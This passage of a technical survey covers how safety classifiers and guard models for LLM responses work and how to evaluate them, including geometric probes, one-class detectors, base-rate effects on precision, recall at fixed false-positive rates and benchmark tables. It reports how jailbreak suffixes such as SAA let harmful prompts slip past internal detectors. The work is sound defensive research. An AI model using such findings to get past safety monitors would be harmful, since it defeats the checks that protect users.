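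The original reference set contains 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. The hidden states come from the last token of the user's instruction. Zhao and colleagues explain this choice in a LessWrong post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Hidden states at that token cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing tokens, cluster by whether the model will refuse. The same formula can measure different things a few tokens apart, so a developer who adapts it to responses has to decide where in the response to take the vector.

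### Distances to prototypes

A single mean can be a poor prototype, or reference point, for a class that has several clusters. The average of texts about explosives and texts about fraud may lie between the two groups and resemble neither.

Qiu and Li therefore give each class several prototypes. They run K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points and finds the centre of each group, separately on the harmful and the harmless vectors. For a new text, they measure the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, to the nearest harmful prototype (*d_H*) and the nearest harmless one (*d_S*). The score is

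p = exp(−d_H/T) / [exp(−d_H/T) + exp(−d_S/T)]

If d_H is 0.2 and d_S is 0.5, a temperature *T* of 0.1 gives a score of 0.95 and a temperature of 1 gives 0.57. *T* affects how spread out the scores are, but not which of two texts scores higher. Qiu and Li choose both *T* and the threshold on validation data.

They present this rule's smaller need for labelled data as an advantage. For the question-answer dataset, 7,919 examples are enough to train the encoder and build the prototypes, while the logistic classifier uses another 36,000. Some of the saving comes from the experiment's design, since a developer could fit the logistic classifier on the same 7,919 examples.

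Cosine distance takes no account of how widely a class spreads. Mahalanobis distance does:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference by that coordinate's variance and adds up the results. A difference of 3 therefore adds much more to the total in a coordinate that varies little than in one that often varies by that much.

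Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, apply this distance to prompts. They take the hidden state at the prompt's last token and compute a safe mean, a harmful mean and one covariance matrix for both classes at each layer. If both classes follow a normal distribution and are equally common, the probability of harm at layer ℓ is

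p_ℓ = exp(−d_H²/2) / [exp(−d_H²/2) + exp(−d_S²/2)]

Chrabąszcz and colleagues print a version without the minus signs and the squares. That version would give the more distant class the higher probability, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

The method then combines the layers into a final score, p = σ(Σ w_ℓ p_ℓ). Training sets the layer weights w_ℓ, with a penalty that pushes many of them to zero, so only the more useful layers contribute.

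Estimating the covariance matrix is the hard part. For a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, the matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, far more than a few thousand examples can determine. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use a ridge-type estimator, which stabilises the matrix so that the software can invert it.

### When a geometric rule is a linear classifier

Some of these rules are linear probes written in another form. With a shared covariance matrix, the difference between the two squared Mahalanobis distances is

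d_S² − d_H² = 2(μ_H − μ_S)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + μ_Sᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_S − μ_Hᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_H

Each squared distance contains the term hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, so subtracting one distance from the other cancels it and leaves a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus a constant. The probability p_ℓ is the sigmoid of half this difference, so it is the output of a linear probe whose weights are computed from means and covariances.

The full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has nearly 17 million entries, but once a developer has multiplied it out, the software needs only 4,096 weights and one constant per layer.

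If all the coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ only rescales the weights, so they point along the mean-difference direction. Llorente-Saguer notes that this is then the same direction given by Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups.

The difference of two cosines is linear as well, if *h* has length 1:

cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_S) = h · (μ_H/‖μ_H‖ − μ_S/‖μ_S‖)

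The part in brackets is a fixed list of weights. Latent Guard is therefore equivalent to an all-layer linear probe, provided the software first scales the hidden state at each layer to length 1.

Small changes to a formula can break the equivalence. Chrabąszcz and colleagues add probabilities from different layers. Each probability is the output of a sigmoid, so the combined score is not linear. It would be linear if they added the logits instead.

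*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) computes several scores for a prompt from the same hidden states. One is the difference between the prompt's ordinary, unsquared distances to two means. The boundary is flat at a threshold of zero, where it consists of the points equally far from both means, and curved at any other threshold. Operators usually move the threshold to reach an acceptable rate of false alarms, so a rule that is linear at its default setting may not be linear in use.

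Sim and Park also compare a prompt's average cosine distance to its *k* nearest harmful training examples with its average distance to its *k* nearest harmless ones. The nearest examples vary by prompt, so no single list of weights can reproduce this score.

Two linear classifiers can still classify the same response differently. A mean-difference direction depends on the average example of each class, whereas weights trained with cross-entropy depend mostly on the examples that the probe gets wrong or nearly wrong. Sim and Park found that the two kinds of weights generalized differently to prompts from unfamiliar benchmarks.

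### Boundaries that bend

If each class has its own covariance matrix, the squared terms no longer cancel. Suppose safe responses lie around 0 on some scale with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful responses lie around 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A response at 1 is one standard deviation from the safe mean and half a standard deviation from the harmful mean, so the rule flags it. A response at −3 is three standard deviations from the safe mean but only 2.5 from the harmful mean, so the rule flags it too. The safe zone runs from −2 to 2/3, which a linear classifier couldn't reproduce because it has only one cut-off on this scale.

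Using several prototypes per class also bends the boundary. With vectors of length 1, the boundary between any harmful prototype and any harmless one is flat. Different pairs of prototypes set the boundary in different places, so the whole boundary consists of flat pieces joined at angles.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn the flat pieces directly. Their Safety Polytope is a region with *K* flat walls, called facets. A text is safe if

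φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every facet k from 1 to K

A "concept encoder" computes the vector *f* from the hidden state, using a linear layer followed by a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training fits the encoder, the facet weights φₖ and the facet thresholds ξₖ. A text counts as unsafe if it breaks any constraint, so the largest value of φₖ · *f* − ξₖ can serve as its score. With one facet, this is an ordinary linear classifier on *f*.

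If a classifier has two facets, f₁ ≤ 1 and f₂ ≤ 4, a text at (1.2, 3) breaks only the first constraint and a text at (0.5, 5) breaks only the second, so each facet can cover a different kind of harm. Chen and colleagues report that their facets specialised in this way, although the training labels were only "safe" and "unsafe".

The loss treats the classes differently:

safe example: Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ)

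unsafe example: max(0, κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z)

The constant κ is a safety margin, and *z* is the facet that the algorithm assigns to the unsafe example. A safe example has to be inside every wall by at least κ, while an unsafe one only has to be outside its assigned wall. With κ = 0.5, a safe example at f₁ = 0.8 adds 0.3 to the loss because it is on the correct side of the first wall but too close to it. Two other penalties discourage large facet weights and keep most entries of *f* near zero.

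Chen and colleagues use the polytope mainly for steering. If the model's hidden state leaves the safe region while it generates a response, their method adjusts the state slightly to bring it back. An output safety classifier could use the same test to block the response.

### One-class rules: the case for and against

The polytope encloses a safe region, but fitting its boundaries requires unsafe examples. A one-class detector learns where safe examples lie, without using unsafe ones, and flags responses far from them, for instance those whose Mahalanobis distance from the safe mean exceeds a cut-off.

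An invented example in two dimensions shows how this differs from a two-class rule. The safe mean is (0, 0) and the harmful mean is (2, 0). Both classes have a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. For a response at (1.2, 3), the squared distances are

d_S² = 1.2²/1 + 3²/9 = 2.44

d_H² = (1.2 − 2)²/1 + 3²/9 = 1.64

The response is closer to the harmful mean, so the two-class rule flags it. Its distance from the safe mean is √2.44 = 1.56, so a one-class rule with a cut-off of 2 allows it. The table shows three more responses.

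| Response | Squared distance to safe mean | Squared distance to harmful mean | Two-class rule | One-class rule, cut-off 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 2.25 | Show | Show |
| (1.2, 3) | 2.44 | 1.64 | Block | Show |
| (3, 3) | 10 | 2 | Block | Block |
| (−3, 0) | 9 | 25 | Show | Block |

In this example, the linear formula reduces to 4x₁ − 4, where x₁ is the first coordinate. The two-class rule flags everything with x₁ above 1, regardless of the second coordinate.

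If both classes follow normal distributions with these means and variances, the one-class rule blocks 13.5% of safe responses and 60% of harmful ones. A two-class rule set to block the same share of safe responses would block 82% of harmful ones. Knowing where the harmful responses lie gives the two-class rule an advantage, as long as future harmful responses lie in the same place.

If an attacker finds a new way to get dangerous answers and these land at (−3, 0), the two-class rule misses all of them and the one-class rule catches them. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) make this argument for one-class rules in *Trust The Typical*. A classifier trained on known attacks needs new examples whenever attackers invent a new method. A one-class rule describes only safe text, so developers don't have to list harms or collect dangerous answers.

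A cut-off of 2 makes sense only in a space with few dimensions. In 1,024 dimensions, a typical safe text lies about 32 units from the mean if the coordinates are independent and each has a variance of 1, because many small deviations add up. Ganguly and colleagues found that the vectors of 10,000 safe texts closely followed this pattern, lying in a thin shell around the mean. Operators therefore have to set the cut-off from real safe examples.

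Their own detector looks at neighbours instead of the distance to a mean. It starts from about 40,000 safe, helpful prompts and converts every text into a vector with each of three sentence encoders. Around each reference text it draws a ball just large enough to reach that text's *k* nearest reference neighbours. It then computes four features for a new text:

- Precision is 1 if the new text falls inside at least one of these balls, and 0 otherwise.
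- Density is the number of balls that contain it, divided by *k* times the number of reference texts.
- Recall uses a ball around the new text, which reaches its *k* nearest neighbours among the texts under test, and gives the share of reference texts inside that ball.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains at least one reference text.

Suppose the reference texts lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and *k* is 1. Each ball then extends one unit in both directions. A new text at 2.5 falls inside one of the three balls, so its precision is 1 and its density is 1/3. A new text at 5 scores 0 on both.

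The three encoders give 12 features in total. Ganguly and colleagues fit a model to the features of safe texts, using a mixture of normal distributions or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the safe points. A text with unusual features gets a high score. Recall and coverage depend on the other texts being tested, so by these definitions the same response could get a different score in a different batch.

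The main objection to all one-class rules is that "unusual" and "harmful" are different properties. A rule may miss clear instructions for making a poison because they resemble thousands of ordinary chemistry answers, and it may block a harmless poem in an invented dialect because nothing in the reference set resembles it.

One demonstration that Ganguly and colleagues present as a success illustrates the second problem. With mathematics problems as the safe set, nearly every method they tried could pick out texts about philosophy, literature or cooking. That is useful for keeping a mathematics tutor on topic, but being off topic doesn't make a text dangerous.

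Their evidence on harmful text that looks typical is mixed. The detector did well on a jailbreak that rewrites harmful requests as a student's innocent-sounding questions. It did much worse on XSTest, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68, depending on the version. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. In most of their tests, the safe texts came from their own reference sources and the harmful texts from another dataset. A detector could therefore score well partly by recognising the source, much as one could have separated Llorente-Saguer's prompts by their punctuation.

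Ganguly and colleagues also tested the methods on model responses, using pairs in which people had preferred one answer to the other. They treated the preferred answers as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. No method did much better than chance. The labels are weak evidence of harm, since an answer can lose a comparison without being dangerous, and some of the "safe" answers contained lists of profanities. They blame the data and conclude that the reference set must contain only text that is really safe. This weakens the claim that one-class rules avoid the work of defining harm, because someone still has to decide what belongs in the reference set.

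In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection. They tested inputs to models that accept images and found that one-class detectors tend to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones. Their alternative learns a projection that separates harmless and malicious inputs, then compares a new input with both classes using either Mahalanobis distances or nearest neighbours. An unusual but harmless input is then far from both classes, so it is no longer flagged just for being far from the safe examples. Unlike one-class detectors, this method requires the developer to have malicious examples.

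## Measuring how much harm is blocked at a given rate of false alarms

Lowering a classifier's threshold increases both correct blocks and false alarms, so a recall of 90% is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The table defines nine measures researchers use to compare classifiers.

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Harmful responses blocked ÷ all harmful responses | How much of the harm does the classifier catch? |
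| False-positive rate | Harmless responses blocked ÷ all harmless responses | How often does a good answer get blocked? |
| Precision | Harmful responses blocked ÷ all responses blocked | How likely is a given block to be correct? |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | How good are precision and recall together, at one threshold? |
| AUROC | Share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful response scores higher | How well do the scores rank responses, over all thresholds? |
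| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | Recall at the threshold where, say, 1% of harmless responses are blocked | How much harm can the operator stop within a budget of false alarms? |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | False-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful responses | How many good answers must the operator lose to stop nearly all the harm? |
| Attack success rate | Attempts that end with a harmful response reaching the user ÷ all attempts | How often does an attacker beat the whole system? |
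| Pass-guardrail rate | Attempts that the classifier lets through ÷ all attempts | How often does an attacker get past the classifier? |

### A million responses, 100 of them harmful

Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are harmful. Classifier A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It blocks 90 harmful responses and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%. Classifier B has the same recall but a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It blocks about 500 harmless responses, so its precision is 15%.

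Recall and the false-positive rate each concern only one class of response, so they don't depend on how common harm is. Precision does. If π is the share of responses that are harmful (the base rate), *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The table applies this formula to both classifiers.

| Share of responses that are harmful | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
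|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 98.9% | 0.94 | 99.9% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 94.8% | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 64.3% | 0.75 |
| 0.01% (the million responses) | 0.9% | 0.02 | 15.3% | 0.26 |

On the balanced benchmark the two classifiers look almost the same, although A blocks 20 times as many harmless answers. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same precision figures, 47.6% and 8.3%, for a deception defence that has A's error rates. It recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, because operators rarely know the true base rate.

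A precision of 0.9% is sometimes acceptable. If a person has to review every block, they read about 112 responses from A to find one harmful one, compared with between six and seven from B. If the system withholds the answer without review, A's false alarm rate of one harmless answer in 100 matters more to users than its precision. An operator might accept that rate for weapons questions but not for a general assistant.

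Low precision also matters less if flagged responses only go to a second check. Of the responses A flags, 0.9% are harmful, about 90 times the share in the whole stream. A second classifier that cleared 95% of A's false alarms would leave about 500, as many as B has. This is the reasoning behind two-stage systems like the one Cunningham and colleagues built, but any harmful response that the second stage clears reduces the final recall.

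Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is almost useless when harm is rare. Classifier A is 99.0% accurate on the million responses, but a classifier that never blocked anything would be 99.99% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that in its own evaluation, correct verdicts on harmless records can keep accuracy high despite many missed risks.

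F1 ignores correct passes, so it avoids that problem, but not all papers calculate it the same way. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) computes it for the unsafe class, as in the table above. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 of the two classes. On the million responses, A has an F1 of 0.02 for the harmful class and 0.99 for the harmless class, so its macro-F1 is 0.51.

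Even with one definition, classifiers with similar F1 scores can have different error rates. Chu and colleagues trained one version of their prompt classifier on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, and another on the natural, mostly safe mix. Their F1 scores were 0.962 and 0.965 on a test set in which 20% of the prompts were unsafe. Their false-positive rates were 0.9% and 0.2%, which would mean about 9,000 and 2,000 false alarms on the harmless responses in the example.

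### Ranking well and still missing the attack

AUROC doesn't require a threshold. Suppose two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.6, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful response scores higher in seven of the eight harmful–harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Like recall, AUROC doesn't change with the base rate.

AUROC's weakness is that it gives weight to thresholds nobody would use. Suppose every harmful response scores higher than 92% of the harmless ones and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, which sounds good. But if the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 5%, the threshold has to be above the scores of all the harmful responses, so recall is zero. At a false-positive rate of just over 8%, recall is 100%. A comparison of probe directions on the same model, covered in a later section, also found large differences in recall that were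 not apparent from AUROC.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at the threshold the operator would use. For a 1% rate, the tester finds the score that only 1% of harmless responses exceed, then calculates the share of harmful responses above it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* reports recall at 1%, 5% and 10% alongside AUROC, on the grounds that harmless prompts dominate real traffic. The false-positive rate at 95% recall fixes the share of harmful responses caught and measures the false alarms. It suits an operator who has decided how much harm to stop and wants to know how many harmless responses would be blocked as a result. If a classifier had to block 20% of harmless responses to reach 95% recall, it would block about 200,000 of them in the example.

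A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee that a system uses a good threshold. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. The study was commissioned and used synthetic messages, not responses from a deployed assistant. On English messages about gambling harm, the service's risk score separated harmful messages from harmless ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A different threshold on the same score would have caught all the harmful messages without any false alarms.

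### Reasoning before the verdict

Guard models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict can do better on average but worse at a strict threshold. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GuardReasoner, a public training set that includes written reasoning. They compared the model's verdicts with and without reasoning on nine test sets, four of prompts and five of model responses. In both modes, the score was the probability of the word "Unsafe" relative to "Safe".

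Reasoning raised average accuracy across all nine sets from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at its default threshold, the reasoning version flagged 15.3% of safe texts, or about 153,000 false alarms in the example. With the threshold raised to give a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. At a rate of 5%, recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without.

Those averages mix prompts and responses. The response sets alone give a less favourable picture of reasoning.

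| Responses from | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 77.3% | 75.0% | 8.4% | 30.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 64.5% | 66.0% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 75.1% | 65.4% | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| HarmBench | 70.9% | 83.4% | 0.0% | 21.2% |
| XSTest | 84.8% | 95.7% | 0.0% | 78.2% |

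Reasoning improved accuracy on all four prompt sets but on only two of the five response sets. It lowered recall at the strict threshold on every response set. This experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that reasoning helps output safety classifiers, even on average.

Chegini and colleagues trace the drop in recall to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each token and measured what the verdict would have been. In one example, a Llama model without the extra training gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe at first and 99% by the end of its reasoning. Averaged over all false alarms, the probability of "Unsafe" rose steadily during the reasoning. Misjudged safe texts therefore end up with scores close to 1, like the truly harmful texts. If the operator sets the threshold high enough to let nearly all the safe texts through, many harmful ones get through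 too.

The size of the effect varies between models. QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, had an average recall of 8.1% at the strict threshold with reasoning and 31.7% without. For the Llama model before fine-tuning, the figures were 29.5% and 31.8%. In some cases, reasoning helped. Qwen2.5-14B caught 28.9% of the harmful HarmBench responses with reasoning and 13.2% without.

Recall also depends on how a guard expresses its confidence. In another test, the researchers asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. When the model answered without reasoning, using that number as the score gave zero recall on all five response sets at a 1% false-positive rate. They attribute this to the coarse scale. If hundreds of texts all get "95", any threshold flags either all of them or none.

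The paper proposes averaging the scores from the two modes. This worked well in its main demonstration, detecting unsupported claims in answers, but is less convincing on the safety sets. For Qwen2.5-32B, average recall was 33.0% with the combined score and 36.1% without reasoning, so adding reasoning would have used more compute while lowering recall.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reports a similar gap. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its small encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items and a reasoning guard caught 10.1%, even though their average F1 scores differed by only about one point. This is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the two models also have different architectures. The paper does rule out the explanation that the reasoning guard's probabilities just need rescaling, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores,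 which rescaling doesn't change.

### When the calibration set doesn't resemble the users

A threshold chosen to flag 5% of a calibration set of harmless examples will flag 5% of harmless real traffic only if that traffic resembles the calibration set. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC*, using four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and prompts from twelve families of jailbreak. The four detectors they tested use a model's internal computations to score prompts, so the results apply to responses only by analogy, but output classifiers also need a calibration set.

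The researchers set each detector's threshold to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of prompts written by real users. There, a detector called MTK had a false-alarm rate of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the chat model. A linear probe and GradSafe, which compares gradients, also exceeded 5% on all four models. The fourth detector, HiddenDetect, exceeded 5% on three.

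Chance doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that a threshold based on 200 examples could plausibly give a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, and most of the results were above that. Setting MTK's threshold with equally few ToxicChat prompts also gave lower rates than setting it with Dolly prompts. One likely cause is that MTK and the probe were trained on harmless examples that included Dolly prompts. Those prompts got unusually low scores, so the threshold was too low for other prompts.

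Using ToxicChat to set the threshold instead brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but recall fell. On Llama 2, its average detection rate across the twelve families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that flagged far more harmless prompts than intended.

MTK also missed some attack families almost completely, which the average did not show. One is SAA, which puts a request into a template and adds a suffix designed to overcome the model's refusal. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but caught only 0.2% of the prompts. On Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.942 and it caught 11.4%. The Llama 2 result closely resembles the invented example above, since raising the actual false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught every SAA prompt.

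The original SAA prompts all shared one underlying request, so the researchers built 850 new ones with different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama 2 and 0.7% on Llama 3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%. The suffix was therefore preventing MTK from detecting requests it could otherwise recognise.

The problem was not limited to MTK. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and chat model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a recall below 20% at the 5% setting. At the 1% setting, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% on average, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962. A low average AUROC can also hide high recall on some prompts. A simple check for improbable text had an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60, but on three of the four models it caught every SAA prompt at the 1% setting.

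### Reference examples change what gets caught

MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. At each layer, it records how many malicious examples rank ahead of the nearest harmless ones. An outlier detector then flags prompts whose pattern across the layers is unusual for harmless text. MTK is therefore a kind of geometric classifier, and its scores depend on which examples are in the bank.

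To measure this dependence, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious examples with prompts in the style of SAA, none of which appeared in the test, and set the threshold again. On Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%. Swapping in 200 ordinary malicious prompts instead left recall at 0.2%, so the gain came from the style of the new examples. However, average recall on the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% with the SAA-style prompts.

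On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and on the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. This result suggests that developers who update a geometric classifier with examples of a new attack should then retest it on all the old ones.

Even redrawing the bank at random could change the outcome. On Mistral, with the test prompts and the outlier detector held fixed, recall on SAA ranged from 0% to 100% between draws. MTK's published seed was also a favourable one. When the researchers repeated the evaluation with about 50 random seeds, it had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They don't speculate about why, but one published run isn't enough to compare such a detector with another.

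### From detected attacks to successful ones

Tehabsim and colleagues do not count a flagged attack prompt as a prevented harm. They checked 40 responses that an automatic grader had labelled harmful and found that only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

The attack success rate measures the outcome for the whole system, while the pass-guardrail rate measures the classifier alone. Wang and colleagues report both. When Llama Guard checked the prompts sent to a Llama 3 model, it let 70.4% of attacks through, but the attack success rate was only 22.7% because the model refused most of the other attacks that got through. The attack success rate without any guard was 23.7%, so Llama Guard contributed very little. A reader who saw only the 22.7% figure might have credited Llama Guard with blocking attacks that the model refused.

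When a guard checks responses, Wang and colleagues count an attack as passing only if harmful content gets through, so the two rates coincide. For Llama Guard both were 22.5%. If *h* is the share of attempts that make the model write a harmful response, then for an output classifier

attack success rate = h × (1 − recall)

If a classifier has 90% recall on the responses of two models, the attack success rate is 5% for a model that complies with half of the attempts and 1% for a model that complies with a tenth, even though the classifier is equally good in both cases.

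Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. For a comparison to be sound, the rates must estimate the same quantity and the measurements must be valid. Studies often break the first condition by counting attempts differently. If an attack works 10% of the time, a study that tries it once per question will report a success rate of about 10%. A study that tries it 20 times per question, and counts a success if any attempt works, will report about 88% if the attempts are independent.

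The validity condition concerns the judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose one system lets through 1% of attacks and another lets through 2%. If the judge recognizes every successful attack but also labels 5% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rates will be about 6% and 7%. The riskier system will look only slightly worse, and testing more attacks won't correct the error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) likewise distinguishes gaps in the evidence that more data would close from those it would not.

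### Sampling error

More data does reduce sampling error, which is largest where harm or false alarms are rare. With a calibration set of 200 harmless examples, a threshold for 1% false alarms is set by just two of them. If the 200 are a random sample of the real traffic and the operator sets the threshold so that exactly two exceed it, the true false-positive rate will be between about 0.4% and 3.1% in 90% of such samples. In the example of a million responses, that range is about 4,000 to 31,000 false alarms.

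Recall needs an interval too. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, works poorly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Tuzhykov uses the Wilson interval instead. If a classifier catches a share *p* of *n* harmful items, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The service that Tuzhykov tested caught 68 of 107 messages in which a third party reported ongoing harm (63.6%, interval 54.1% to 72.1%). It caught 95.1% of messages written by the perpetrators (interval 93.4% to 96.4%). The intervals are far apart, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

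When a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* harmless items, the formula's upper limit on the false-positive rate is z²/(n + z²). The service raised none on about 115 harmless English messages in one fraud category, so its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. Its precision was 100% on this test set, where about half the messages were harmful. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, Tuzhykov's cautious estimate of precision would be 19.5%. To show by this method that a false-positive rate is below 0.05%, like Classifier B's, a tester would need about 7,700 harmless examples with no false alarms.

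Comparing two classifiers takes a different calculation if both have scored the same items. Suppose one catches 90 of 100 harmful responses and the other catches 84. Their separate intervals, 82.6% to 94.5% and 75.6% to 89.9%, overlap, but the difference could still be statistically significant. McNemar's test uses only the responses on which the classifiers disagree, because those that both catch or both miss can't show which is better. If the classifiers are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other.

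The table shows two ways in which the same totals could arise.

| | Only the first classifier catches it | Only the second catches it | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Many disagreements | 14 | 8 | 0.29 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the classifiers are equally good. Six disagreements that all favour one classifier are fairly strong evidence, while a split of 14 to 8 could easily be luck. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only "90% against 84%". Tuzhykov used the same test to compare the service's verdicts on English messages and their Ukrainian translations. The service was right only in English on four pairs and only in Ukrainian on seven, which gives a p-value of 0.55.

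A fair comparison of recall also requires thresholds that give both classifiers the same false-positive rate. Otherwise the classifier with the lower threshold has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

These calculations assume that the test items are independent. Five hundred SAA prompts built on one request are closer to one example than to 500, so an interval that treats them as separate will be too narrow. An interval also applies only to the kind of text in the sample. The service in Tuzhykov's study caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Claude, with an interval from 91.4% to 95.3%, but it caught 19 of 28, or 67.9%, in a small set written by a Qwen model.

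## Comparisons on labelled collections of responses

The easiest way to compare classifiers is to run them all on a fixed set of responses already labelled as harmful or harmless. This suits guard models, which need only the text. A safety head is harder to test this way, because the model it is attached to must first process responses that another model wrote. Most published tables therefore compare guard models with each other, and usually report F1.

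### The response sets

Most comparisons use the same six collections. Researchers often use only a sample of a collection, so the number of responses can differ between comparisons. The table gives the number of responses from each collection that *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used to compare 18 guard models.

| Collection | Responses used by Zhu and colleagues | Contents |
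|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (2023) | 500 | Question-answer pairs, with 14 categories of harm |
| SafeRLHF (2023) | 2,000 | Question-answer pairs; a later release adds three severity levels |
| HarmBench (2024) | 602 | Responses from a framework for automated red teaming |
| WildGuardTest (2024) | 1,709 | Responses to both harmful and harmless prompts |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | 813 | Responses covering a broad range of harms |
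| XSTest responses (2024) | Not used | Responses to safe prompts that look dangerous, and to unsafe counterparts |

All six collections appeared by 2025, so none of them contains responses from the models that people use now. F1 also depends on the share of harmful responses in the test data. For the later SafeRLHF release, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports a severity classifier's precision, recall and false-positive rate, which together imply that about a third of the test pairs were unsafe. Samples in other papers may have a different share.

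*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer collection with more recent responses. The researchers gave 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public datasets to four models: ordinary versions of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and a copy of each edited to suppress refusals. The models also wrote out their reasoning, which has its own safety labels. After removing incomplete outputs, the researchers kept 5,000 of the 7,972 possible cases.

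Three larger language models then labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. People stepped in only when no model in the majority could quote a passage from the text to support its label. A guard's score on TRACE therefore mostly measures how often it agrees with the majority of these models. Under this labelling, 45% of the final responses were unsafe.

### Eighteen guard models on the same responses

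The table shows ten rows from the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, with F1 for the harmful class in per cent. Their average is weighted by dataset size. The last column, added here, is the unweighted average across all five datasets.

| Guard model | HarmBench | Aegis 2.0 | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | BeaverTails | Weighted average | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.1 | 86.2 | 70.7 | 79.2 | 87.4 | 78.8 | 82.1 |
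| GuardReasoner 8B | 85.6 | 80.8 | 69.7 | 78.1 | 89.0 | 77.3 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 86.7 | 86.3 | 63.4 | 80.2 | 86.4 | 76.3 | 80.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.4 | 83.0 | 66.8 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 84.2 | 83.9 | 67.1 | 78.4 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
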